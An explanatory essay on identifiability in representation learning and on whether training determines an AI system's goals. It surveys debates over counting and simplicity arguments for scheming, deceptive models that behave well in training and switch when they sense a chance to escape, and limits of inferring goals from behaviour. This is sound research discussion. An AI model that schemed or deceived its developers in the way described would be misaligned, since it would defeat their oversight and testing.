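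The proof first shows that a network can achieve zero distance and a perfectly even spread at once. Darmois's construction can turn the content into evenly spread coordinates, and these coordinates agree for both pictures because the pictures have the same content. (The same construction makes factors unrecoverable in the general case.) Every network that minimizes the formula must therefore achieve both zero distance and a perfectly even spread. If its description depended on style anywhere, the two descriptions would differ for some share of the pairs, and the average distance would be above zero. And a description that depends only on content, with as many coordinates as there are content factors, can't spread evenly if it loses some of the content. The argument assumes that f is smooth and invertible, that every style factor has some chance of changing, and that the number of content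 factors is known.

There is no such guarantee for style. Suppose there is one content factor c, one style factor s and an invertible network that only has to make its first coordinate agree across each pair, as in another of their theorems. The descriptions (c, s) and (c, s + c) both do this perfectly, and more pairs would never favour one over the other. The first coordinate contains only content, while the second may contain any mixture of content and style that keeps the whole description invertible. So a training signal can determine one part of a description and leave another undetermined, as the hypothesis about capabilities and goals requires.

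Whoever makes the pairs decides which part is recoverable. If the pairs kept the hue and changed the rectangle's dimensions, the hue would be recoverable instead of the dimensions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the transformations is arguably a form of weak supervision. With other kinds of data, a learner can recover the part that changes. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, consider a learner with data from several environments, each of which alters the behaviour of an unknown group of variables. They give conditions under which the learner can recover all the altered variables as a block. The alterations must be diverse enough, and the block must contain the direct causes of every variable in it.

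In simulations with five content and five style factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict content almost perfectly from the learned description. Their predictions of style had an R² of only 0.07 (where 1 is perfect) when the factors were independent, but 0.80 when the factors depended on each other and content influenced style. A description that depends only on content can still help predict style if the two are related.

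Rendered images of three-dimensional objects gave messier results. After a network was trained on pairs of small crops, its description gave the background hue perfectly but the object's class only 14 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the seven classes. When the pairs were also recoloured so that their hues no longer matched, the description gave the correct class every time. The crops must therefore have left enough information to learn the class, and the first network seems to have relied on the background hue because it was an easier way to match the pictures. The theorem describes a network that has fully minimized the formula, which would have kept everything the two pictures shared.

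### Assumptions about the generator

A learner with neither labels nor pairs has to assume something about how the factors produce the pictures. *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) assumes *local isometry*, which means that a small step in the factors changes the picture by a proportionate amount, whatever the starting point or direction. For example, when a white square moves slightly to the right on a black background, a strip along its right edge turns white and an equal strip along its left edge turns black. The strips are the same size wherever the square starts.

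Two isometric generators that produce the same pictures can differ only by a rigid motion, such as a rotation. The scrambling step in program B bends the square of factor values and stretches some regions more than others, so if program A is isometric, B is not. Linear ICA can then remove the remaining rotation if the factors are independent and not Gaussian. Horan and colleagues found that a method based on these properties consistently recovered the factors in many artificial data sets, while standard autoencoders did not. Isometry is a strict requirement. It fails if the white square can also vary in size, because a larger square has longer edges, so moving it the same distance changes more pixels.

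Simon and colleagues, whose orthogonality condition came up in connection with the theorem, let the size of the steps vary and restrict only their directions. For every pair of factors z<sub>i</sub> and z<sub>j</sub>, they require

(∂f/∂z<sub>i</sub>) · (∂f/∂z<sub>j</sub>) = 0.

Each derivative lists how much every pixel changes when one factor increases slightly. When the two lists are multiplied pixel by pixel, the results must add to zero. This holds, for instance, if one factor brightens only the left half of a picture and the other only the right half.

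It is not sufficient for the factors to have effects at right angles. If the two halves of the picture brighten equally fast, the sum and difference of the factors also have effects at right angles. Simon and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ball on a rectangular field. Its position can be described by distances along the two sides or by distance and direction from the centre. In both descriptions, changing one number moves the ball at right angles to the movement produced by changing the other. Simon and colleagues therefore also require that every combination of factor values within a bounded range can occur. On the rectangular field, the distances along the sides meet this requirement, but distance and direction do not, because the largest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners. On a circular field, distance and direction would meet it instead. Which factors can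 be recovered therefore depends on which situations the data include as well as on how the factors affect the picture.

This requirement is weaker than independence. Altitude and temperature are correlated, but a room on a mountain can still be heated. If one factor completely determined the other, some combinations would never occur and the guarantee would not apply.

Factors may also be unrecoverable even when all their combinations occur. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, show this with a square evenly filled with points. They rotate the points inside a circle by an angle that depends on the distance from the centre and falls to zero at the circle's edge. The points still fill the square evenly, but each new coordinate depends on both old ones. Orthogonality excludes this case because the varying rotation shears small squares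 into slanted shapes.

The proof that the two conditions work together starts at the boundary of the set of possible factor values. Once each factor is on a scale from 0 to 1, this set is a square, or a cube in more dimensions. Any rival description must fill the same shape, and the function connecting the two descriptions maps edges to edges and corners to corners. At a corner, the rival's axes must therefore line up with the true ones. A further technical condition extends this alignment to the whole square. It requires, roughly, that varying several factors together reveals nothing beyond what varying them one at a time reveals.

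Simon and colleagues checked the result by training 720 *normalizing flows*, networks that convert data into latent variables through an invertible function. All the models fitted the data about equally well. Those without a penalty for non-orthogonal effects consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. The researchers had generated the data with orthogonal functions, so the experiment shows that the penalty works when the data match its assumption of orthogonality.

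They say that they challenge the impossibility claim because they treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a factor, rather than as a property to check in each data set. By that definition, if the numbers that program A draws are factors, program B's are not, so a method that doesn't recover B's numbers hasn't failed. But the theorem still holds, because it also covers generators like B.

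The properties people care about also may not satisfy a given definition. The brightness of the light on a wall and the paleness of its paint are different properties, but they change many of the same pixels in much the same way. Recovering both requires a different assumption. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) offers one based on sparsity. For every factor, there must be a set of observed variables that have only that factor in common, and the learner looks for the description with the fewest connections between factors and observations. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) treats orthogonality as one of a broader class of such constraints on the generator.

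### Why variational autoencoders often separate factors

Ordinary VAEs separate the factors fairly well on some data sets, even though they have no labels and no explicit orthogonality penalty. The rotation example casts doubt on the common explanation that this happens because training pushes their coordinates towards independence. Simon and colleagues add that normalizing flows are under the same pressure but do not usually separate factors.

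They attribute this to the format of the encoder's output. For each picture, the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each coordinate. These define an ellipse whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, and the decoder has to redraw the picture from a random point in it. Suppose that hue affects the pixels much more strongly than position does. The ellipse should then be narrow in the direction of hue for accurate redrawing, but it can be wide in the direction of position. If the coordinates were hue plus position and hue minus position, this would require a tilted ellipse, which the format does not allow. The model therefore does better when hue and position each have their own coordinate. If both affected the pixels equally, a circle would be best and the format would favour no direction. Simon and colleagues credit *Embrace the Gap* (2022), by Reizinger and colleagues, with a proof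 that this format leads to orthogonal effects.

To test the explanation, they replaced the ellipse with a flexible shape and changed nothing else in the model or its training. The flexible model should match the independent target distribution better, so it should also separate the factors better if independence were responsible. Instead, its average score fell on all five metrics on both data sets. The mutual information gap dropped from 0.11 to 0.04 on simple flat shapes and from 0.23 to 0.06 on three-dimensional scenes. Scores varied a lot between the ten random seeds, but the direction of the change was the same throughout. So a detail of the output format, which designers usually choose to simplify the calculations, can help determine which factors a network separates.

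### The same answer or the right answer

When two training runs end in different descriptions, at least one of them has not found the true factors. Agreement between runs doesn't show that they have found them, because a learner could return the same scrambled description every time. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation *statistically identifiable* if every successful run produces the same one, up to a small error and a simple transformation such as a rotation, and *structurally identifiable* if every successful run produces the one that matches the hidden variables behind the data. The VAEs of Locatello and colleagues were not consistent across runs, since their results depended heavily on the random seed.

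Their main theorem concerns consistency. Suppose that every successful run of a network gives the same final outputs. The theorem implies that the representation in an earlier layer is also the same across runs, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ.

Here L measures how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances, and c and Δ do not depend on the model. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, L is 0 and so is the error. The distances between points in the earlier layer then match those between the outputs. Both runs have the same outputs, so one run's representation must be a rigidly moved copy of the other's. The bound grows quickly at first, since a distortion of 1 per cent makes the square root 0.14.

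This theorem needs no strong assumption about how the data arose, but structural identifiability does. Nelson and colleagues prove it for autoencoders that reconstruct their data perfectly, assuming that the true generator also roughly preserves distances and that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. Linear ICA can then remove the remaining rotation. So a property of the network can make separately trained networks agree, but recovering the true factors also requires a similar property in the process that generated the data. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that they have found the true factors.

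They tried the recipe on OpenPhenom, a large network that learned from microscope images of cells by filling in hidden patches. Biologists want to know whether a gene edit has changed the cells, but images also differ for technical reasons, such as which plate the cells were on. The researchers first *whitened* the network's representation, making its coordinates uncorrelated and equal in variance, and then rotated it with ICA. They trained a classifier to distinguish edited cells from unedited ones and tested it on plates it had not seen. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for three of the six genes, measured as the probability that it ranks a random edited sample above a random unedited one. The last column shows how much better the most useful quarter of the coordinates predicted the edit than the rest did.

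| Representation | EIF3H | MTOR | PLK1 | Advantage of the top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.682 | 0.663 | 0.803 | 16% |
| Whitened | 0.724 | 0.690 | 0.811 | 33% |
| Whitened, random rotation | 0.725 | 0.679 | 0.792 | 29% |
| Whitened, ICA rotation | 0.749 | 0.705 | 0.815 | 39% |

A rotation neither adds nor removes information, but it helps here because the classifier consists of decision trees, which examine one coordinate at a time. ICA beat both the whitened representation and the random rotation for all six genes, so its axes were better suited to the task, though the gains over whitening alone were at most 0.025. Nobody has a list of the true biological factors to compare the axes with, so the evidence that they correspond to real factors is indirect.

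## Whether training can build capabilities and leave the goal open

No theorem shows whether training can determine a system's capabilities and leave its goal open, the way training on pairs of pictures can determine content and leave style open. Researchers have argued about the question informally, often in comment threads on the forum LessWrong. The AI safety researchers Hubinger, John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes argue that a bias towards short programs can explain why networks generalize and still leave open what a capable system aims at. Belrose, Pope and the researchers Beren Millidge and Alex Turner doubt this. Some of their objections concern what is being counted, and others concern the kind of system that training is assumed to build.

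### Counting programs

The parody about overfitting counted functions, meaning complete lists of inputs and outputs. In a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger replied with the example of data points that lie on a line. By the parody's reasoning, a learner should memorize the points, because there are many ways to do that and only one way to implement the line. Hubinger thinks this count is wrong because many programs implement the same line. Adding comments or other text that has no effect to the shortest program produces more of them.

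Another commenter suggested treating a network's memory as a one-megabyte program file, or 8 million bits. If a table of the training answers takes up half the file, the other half can contain anything, so there are 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> files with that table. A program that works out the answers from a simple rule might need only 1,000 bytes (a figure chosen here for illustration), which leaves 7,992,000 bits free. The files containing the rule would then outnumber those containing the table by a factor of 2<sup>3,992,000</sup>.

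Each extra bit in a program halves the number of files that contain it, so a given program of L bits appears in a fraction 2<sup>−L</sup> of all the files. The theory of induction formalizes this idea as the *universal prior*, in which a computer reads its program from a tape and each bit on the tape is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Short programs get most of the probability, so a learner with this prior gives a short rule a higher probability than a long table.

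Someone who counts programs, like someone who counts parameter settings, would therefore expect networks to learn to add.

### The goal as the unfilled part

Byrnes explains why the same prior might leave the goal open. He compares the text "The goal is helpfulness" with the shorter text "The goal is". A program that contains only the shorter text still ends up with a goal, because it reads whatever bits come next in memory. Counting gives the same result, since a great many goals could follow those words and helpfulness is only one of them. Byrnes therefore treats counting and simplicity as two versions of one argument.

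If every candidate program consists of the same planning engine followed by a code for its goal, the engine's length cancels out, however long it is. A goal with an L-bit code then accounts for 2<sup>−L</sup> of the ways to complete the program. If the intended goal has a 10-bit code, its share is 1/1,024, or about 0.1 per cent. With a 20-bit code, its share is about one in a million.

The intended goal can have a tiny share even if it is simpler than every alternative, a case Hubinger allows for. Suppose that its code has 10 bits and every other goal has an 11-bit code. The 10-bit code uses up two of the 2,048 possible 11-bit strings, leaving 2,046 for other goals. Each of these is half as likely as the intended goal, but together they account for 99.9 per cent of the completions.

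This calculation relies on two premises:

- The engine and the goal are separate, so that the same engine works with any goal and no goal needs a longer engine than another.
- Every goal fits the training data, because a system with the wrong goal will understand its situation and behave well for strategic reasons.

The second premise explains the difference between goals and addition. A program that adds incorrectly gives wrong answers in training, so the training data rule it out. A mouse that avoids cheese likewise loses reward. But if a system would behave well in training whatever its goal, the data rule out no goals, and each goal is as probable after training as it was before.

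Byrnes accepts that the counting argument also makes deception and long-term planning unlikely at the outset, since most programs can do neither. He replies that the argument is about powerful systems, and that assuming such a system already means assuming that training produced these abilities. He also accepts that the second premise fails for simple game-playing agents, which cannot scheme, and was unsure how well it described the language models of the time. He agrees that the counting argument provides negligible evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

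The 0.1 per cent share also depends on the assumption that only one goal leads to good behaviour without scheming. Another commenter pointed out, and Hubinger agreed, that many things might track reward almost perfectly and that a system could pursue any of them directly. If there were 100 such goals, each with a 10-bit code, their combined share would be 9.8 per cent. Most of them would not be exactly what the developers intended, but some might still be safe in practice, for instance because they concern only the near future.

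The same commenter offered a version of the argument that depends less on imaginary codes. To perform well, a network has to predict many distant consequences of its actions, but it needs only one computation that closely matches reward. If the goal were a random combination of the quantities the network computes, it would be more likely to concern distant outcomes than to match reward. This version still assumes that something like a random draw determines the goal.

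The length of a code also depends on the language. If the system's internal language had a 3-bit code for the intended goal, that goal's share would be 12.5 per cent. *Scheming AIs* describes discussions of simplicity as often too vague, and Belrose and Pope develop this criticism. In an efficient language, likely outcomes have short codes, so calling a goal simple just means that it is likely. An intuition that some goal is simple is then little evidence that training will produce it. As with the disentanglement theorem, the conclusion depends on a bias that the training data do not supply.

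### Which measure to use

Belrose objected to Hubinger that a prior favouring short programs is a substantive assumption about what is likely, not a principle of indifference. Nobody can assign equal probability to every infinite string of bits, and the universal prior instead gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs. Hubinger answered that the derivation begins with indifference, because each new bit on the tape is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this. Belrose maintained that the preference comes from the further requirement that the program eventually stop.

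A participant in a later review of the essay objected more generally that one can't just count possibilities when some are much more probable than others, and that the term "counting argument" is confusing if it covers every correct argument about probability. Someone replied that one can count the possibilities and then multiply by their relative probabilities, as in any calculation of likelihoods in a finite case. The respondent did not much like the term either, and agreed that every such argument needs a measure, meaning a rule for how much weight each possibility gets.

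On that reply, the arithmetic is right but the result depends on the weights. Belrose and Pope cite Bertrand's paradox, a classic example of this dependence. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if the two endpoints are random. It is 1/2 if the chord crosses a random radius at right angles, at a random point along it. It is 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Each procedure chooses something uniformly at random, so calling the chord "random" doesn't determine which procedure to use.

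For networks, one could likewise spread probability evenly over functions, over the bits of a program or over parameter settings. Training adjusts parameters, and Turner notes some evidence that the volume of parameter space a function occupies predicts well how often training finds it. Hubinger concedes that parameter space is the right place to count, but says nobody understands it well enough to do so effectively, and Turner agrees.

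Turner and Hubinger draw different conclusions from this. Turner thinks a repaired argument would have to compare the volume of parameter settings that produce schemers with the volume that produce other capable systems. It would also have to allow for symmetries, since rearranging a network's units gives different parameters but the same behaviour. Nobody has made that comparison, so he treats the counting argument as providing almost no evidence. Hubinger thinks simple priors over programs are imperfect but useful models, partly because formal models prevent mistakes like counting functions. He has also said that he now expects more from experiments than from theory.

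Belrose rejected the program models more firmly, because a network has a fixed structure and size and does a fixed amount of calculation, so training never chooses between long and short programs. Hubinger replied that he usually restricts the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size. Belrose then named the neural network Gaussian process as a more realistic alternative. It is a mathematical description of the functions that very wide networks compute when their parameters are random. Hubinger said this was exactly the sort of counting he liked, but warned that it is hard to get from such low-level properties to a high-level one like deception, and Belrose had not seen anyone do so.

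The calculation shows that a bias towards short programs can leave the goal open, which answers the objection that anyone who uses a counting argument must also predict overfitting. It does not show whether the biases of real networks have this form, and the 0.1 per cent figure is not an estimate for any real network.

### What generalization reveals about goals

Belrose and Pope could respond that, whatever the right measure is, we already know that training strongly favors networks that behave well on new data. Carlsmith questions how much this reveals about goals. In a comment under their essay, he imagines a man called Bob who went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, a Chinese restaurant seems quite likely. We then learn that Bob played golf on an earlier outing, although the city had 1,000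 cinemas and only 100 golf courses, so counting the options would have wrongly suggested a cinema. Carlsmith doubts that this should change anyone's mind much about the restaurant, because Bob's choice of golf is little evidence of his taste in food.

Carlsmith says overfitting is relevant to scheming only if there is a property that training favours, that generalizing networks have and that schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but people already dispute whether it favours schemers. Another candidate is behaving similarly on training data and new data. Carlsmith replies that a schemer pursues the same goal in both settings, so it's unclear in what sense it lacks this property.

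Belrose and Pope suggest two properties of modern deep networks that would work against scheming. They describe these networks as collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. They also point out that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could now escape.

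These suggestions are more useful than the parody because they concern the actual biases of networks. However, a bias strong enough to prevent scheming in this way might also prevent some of the capabilities that the argument takes for granted. A capable planner also needs long chains of reasoning, and sometimes has to act very differently because of a small detail, as when a chess player notices that one pawn has moved. A weaker bias could still count against schemers, because they have to do some extra reasoning. Carlsmith gives more weight to this disadvantage than to the possible simplicity of a schemer's goal. Byrnes similarly concedes that if training favours fast programs, that is evidence against deception, since a deceptive system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story.

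Belrose and Pope also write that deep learning is biased towards networks that generalize as humans want, since otherwise it would not be economically useful. One commenter replied that the biases of networks have nothing to do with human wishes. Developers have learned to predict how networks will generalize, and when a network generalizes badly, they collect more varied data and try again. This works only for failures they can see. It would correct a network that adds incorrectly, but not a schemer that behaves well whenever its developers test it.

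### The cost of a goal slot

The calculation also assumes that the engine is separate from the goal. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge (2023) explains why training might not produce such a system. He begins with a fully separable design with a world model, a planner and a reward function. The planner uses the world model to predict the consequences of possible actions, ranks them using the reward function and picks the best plan. Someone could replace the reward function without changing the other two parts.

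Many trained systems instead use *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which a network learns directly which action to take, or how much reward to expect from an action, without working through the consequences each time. Millidge describes this as *amortizing* planning, since the system does the computation once, during training, and reuses the result. The learned policy (the rule that selects its actions) then depends on the reward function it was trained with, and may perform very badly on a different one. Even the network's knowledge of the world may be specialized, because training on a single reward does not push the network to retain information that doesn't help earn that reward.

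In a maze with 100 open squares, a table with the best move from each square to one fixed target needs about 100 entries, while a table for every possible target needs about 10,000. If the system only ever has to reach the cheese, 99 per cent of the larger table is wasted. A search procedure could replace the larger table with a map and a few lines of code, but it might have to examine up to 100 squares each time it planned.

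Millidge concludes that complete separation of goals from capabilities is one end of a trade-off between flexibility and efficiency, and that there is no reason to expect it by default. He thinks that both humans and powerful networks lie somewhere in between. The longer version of *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes the claim that engineers could build a highly intelligent system with any goal from the claim that a single system could switch between arbitrary goals while it runs. Millidge's argument concerns only the second claim.

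Several commenters replied that only the claim about design matters for safety, since a system with one bad goal is dangerous whether or not anyone can replace that goal. But the calculation of 2<sup>−L</sup> requires more than the possibility of building a system with any goal. All these systems must also have the same description length apart from their goal codes, as they would if they shared one reusable engine. If each goal needed its own specialized skills, the lengths would no longer cancel out. A system trained only to collect coins would have learned skills for that task but none for an unrelated long-term project.

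On this view, a system learns its goal together with its skills, because the skills are specific to the goal. One commenter observed that Millidge's argument implies an AI trained to chat will be easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to align with seeking power, while the reverse will be true of an AI trained to win long strategic games. The choice of training tasks would therefore matter a great deal, and some tasks could teach bad goals.

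Belrose and Pope rely on Millidge's argument and add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. Wentworth does not think this counts against a goal slot, because evolution also shaped whole organisms rather than separate parts, and organisms still ended up highly modular. Belrose replies that modularity is too vague an idea to be useful. Wentworth agrees that it has no good formal definition yet but denies that this makes the concept confused.

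Belrose and Pope also argue that a goal slot might have little influence on behaviour even if it existed. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system picks the plan with the lowest score. One might call avoiding lawsuits its inner goal, but its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose. If the number of proposals grew enormously, the system would find plans that exploited quirks of the classifier rather than start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. For example, it might pick a plan that tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

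The example shows that a system can have a component labelled "objective" without having a coherent aim in the world. Wentworth largely accepts this, though he expects training to push an internal objective towards matching real features of the environment. The hospital system is also a weak planner, because it can only filter complete plans that something else has proposed. Belrose and Pope reply that any real search would share the basic problem, because it would still use an internal score to select among internal computations.

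### Search as the compressed solution

John Wentworth answers the argument from cost by suggesting that a reusable planner may be the easiest thing for training to find. His *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. Such a process is *retargetable*, since giving it a different goal produces a different plan.

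He argues that people who think search is too inefficient usually imagine a method that proposes complete plans at random and discards the bad ones. Efficient planners break a problem into parts. Someone planning a grocery trip first looks for a free hour, because time is scarce, and only then picks a shop near wherever they will be. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle finds routes to places on the way, such as Sacramento. Each of these is the same kind of problem with a different destination, so the program can call the same procedure again.

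The most direct reply to Millidge is that a system with one final goal still has to reach many intermediate ones, so the ability to plan for other goals is not wasted. A planner that accepts any of these goals takes less space than a separate routine for each. If the network in the maze had to fetch a key before reaching the cheese, it would need no new skill if it could already plan a path to any square, but it would do badly if it could reach only the cheese.

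Wentworth similarly argues that *heuristics*, the rules of thumb that make search fast, depend heavily on the environment and much less on the goal. A planner can create them by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the target roughly indicates which way to go. Straight-line distance is also useful for most road trips, wherever they end, and finding a free hour first is useful for a busy person planning either a meeting or a workout. Much of what a system learns while pursuing one goal would therefore also serve others.

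Wentworth then argues that training favours compact solutions. Suppose a network has 100 parameters and one solution depends on only 60 of them. The other 40 can take any values, so the solution occupies a large volume of parameter space and training is more likely to find it. If the tasks vary enough and the network can represent a general planner, Wentworth expects training to favour a few general components over many specialized ones. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, adds that the world also pushes agents towards generality, because they often face situations for which they could not have memorized a response. Wentworth agrees that he had left out an important point.

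The researcher Ivan Vendrov disputed the step about compactness. He argued that networks generalize because training with *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the parameters, finds solutions with small parameter values. Such solutions need not have short descriptions. He added that if many parameters were free, engineers should be able to compress a language model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100. He wrote in 2022 that they had managed about a factor of two before performance fell sharply.

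Lucius Bushnaq replied that a factor of two would already mean a lot of freedom, since half of the directions in parameter space would be free. The free directions also need not line up with individual parameters. If a network depends only on the sum of two parameters, it has one free direction, because raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, but an engineer can't simply delete either one. Bushnaq also described unpublished mathematics that suggested a link between small parameters and simple solutions. Vendrov kept his objection to the compactness argument, but said that the rest of Wentworth's essay, especially the part about generating heuristics, had made him think search inside networks was substantially more likely.

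In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Wentworth wrote that nobody understands either search or the biases of networks well enough to formalise his argument. He also doubted, with low confidence, that general-purpose search is the compact solution in current kinds of network, and he expected most of the danger to come from designs that differ from them in important ways.

### Whether training rewards a reusable planner

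Millidge and Wentworth are partly talking about different resources. Millidge stresses the time a system spends planning at every step and the information it has to store for goals it never pursues. Wentworth stresses the number of parameters a solution needs. In the maze, the search procedure is shorter than the table for all targets but takes longer to run. Either could be right about a given system, depending on which resource is scarcer.

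Ordinary network training does little to penalize computation time directly. A network of fixed size does the same amount of calculation for each output whether it searches or recalls a memorized answer, so specializing saves no time once the design is settled. However, the fixed size limits how many steps of a search can fit into one output. Vendrov notes that calling the same procedure repeatedly is natural for recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, but not for transformers. Wentworth observes that a language model can get around this by imitating a person who thinks out loud, so that part of the search happens in the text rather than inside the network.

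The strength of Wentworth's argument also depends on how varied the training tasks are. A planner that can pursue many targets is of little use to a network that always pursues the same one in similar surroundings. The argument is much stronger for a network that works on long and varied projects, because it constantly meets new subproblems. Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of scheming concerns models trained on varied, long, real-world tasks, so Millidge's argument is weakest for those models.

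The two sides disagree about whether training rewards a reusable planner. If it doesn't, the engine and the goal are not separate, and the arithmetic with goal codes does not apply. If it does, the hypothesis about open goals becomes more plausible but still does not follow. Wentworth's argument concerns a planner that accepts many targets, and something in the system has to supply them. In a car with a route planner, a component that reads the driver's request might do this. Training would shape that component too, because a car that drove to the wrong town would lose reward.

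A commenter on Millidge's essay suggested that large models trained on human text have a limited form of this flexibility, since they can pursue any goal a human might plausibly have. Such a model could have a highly reusable planner and still get its targets from its instructions in a way that training had thoroughly tested. Its final goal would be open only if every goal also fit the training data, which is true only once the model understands its situation well enough to scheme.

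The order in which a system learns things therefore matters. In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith notes that counting and simplicity arguments both leave out the path that training takes and cover only where it might end. Suppose a network starts to pursue targets before it can reason about its own training. It then earns less reward if it pursues a badly wrong target, so training does shape its goal, though the network may still confuse the intended target with something that always accompanies it, like the cheese and the dish. If the network later becomes able to scheme, it already has a goal, which need not be picked by anything like a random draw. Which goals remain possible would then depend on what the earlier training had failed to distinguish.

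## Whether behaviour determines a goal

The arguments about counting, cost and search mostly assume that a trained system has some particular goal, whatever determined it. Results in reinforcement learning and decision theory show that researchers could not work out that goal even by watching the system in every situation it might ever meet, unless they also made assumptions that no observation supports. These results are the main formal reason to doubt that a goal is a determinate factor.

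### Planners and rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that the observed person acts optimally, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without knowing how rational the person is.

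They describe a person with two functions. The reward function R scores every action in every state. The *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy π, which gives the person's action in each state:

p(R) = π.

The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, to set aside the problem of limited data. The observer can already predict every action and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

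The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that outputs π for every reward function, including R. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

Suppose that someone always walks to the kitchen, whichever room they start in. At least three explanations fit:

- The walker wants to go there and plans well. The reward function gives 1 to each step the walker takes and 0 to every alternative, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
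- The walker hates going there and plans perversely. The reward function gives −1 to each step the walker takes and 0 to every alternative, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- The walker has a fixed habit and no preference. The reward is always 0, and the planner outputs the same walk for any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such explanations degenerate. The first two put all the information about the walk into the reward function, and the third puts it all into the planner. Explaining everything a person does in their life by saying they wanted to do it would treat every mistake as something they wanted, even though that explanation sounds sensible for a single walk to the kitchen.

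The three explanations give the same prediction for every step the walker will ever take, so more observation cannot show which is correct. The maze with the cheese and the dish is different, because moving the cheese off the dish shows which of the two the mouse was heading for.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose a robot has to take the walker to either the kitchen or the garden, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. Whichever it picks might be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2 compared with the best choice. If it tosses a coin, its average loss is at most 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

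### Why simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. The counting argument also ranked programs by length, but those programs were candidates for what training would produce, while Armstrong and Mindermann's are explanations of a policy that the observer already knows.

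Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the policy has 1,000,000 bits, and that it takes 100 bits of code to apply a planner to a reward function and another 100 to turn a policy into a fixed habit. Every pair that fits then needs at least 999,900 bits, while the fixed habit needs at most 1,000,100, so no explanation can be more than 200 bits simpler than the habit.

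Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than the policy it explains, because it would have to specify the form and size of all the person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A degenerate explanation only has to reproduce these choices, but a sensible one also has to identify which part of each choice was a mistake. People disagree about that, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so finding the mistakes seems to require information that the policy does not contain. This argument is plausible, but it does not prove the conjecture.

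A related result does not need the conjecture. If the negative of a planner p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. Adding the two minus signs takes very little code, so even if the observer found a sensible explanation, simplicity would give almost no reason to prefer it to one in which the person wants the exact opposite.

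These results depend on the programming language, as do the lengths of the goal codes in the counting argument. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as negating a reward function take little code. Ordinary languages meet this condition, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalizing computation time, but the fixed habit runs about as fast as the policy. Penalizing only complex reward functions favours the habit, whose reward is always 0, and penalizing only complex planners favours the explanations in which the planner picks the highest or lowest number.

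The observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants.

There may still be a fact about what the walker wants. The shortest program for walking to the kitchen from anywhere probably contains a search procedure with the kitchen as its target. If we call the whole program a planner and add a reward of 0, the search procedure still has the same target.

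Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which an agent's program could help identify its goal. Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same call. Her program would estimate her chances from the cards if she had the first motive and from Bob's behaviour if she had the second, but someone reading it would have to know what its variables stood for.

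### What each kind of data leaves open

Most researchers deal with the problem by assuming a particular planner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows how much ambiguity is left when this assumption is correct and the data are unlimited. For several kinds of data, it identifies which changes to the reward function would not affect the data.

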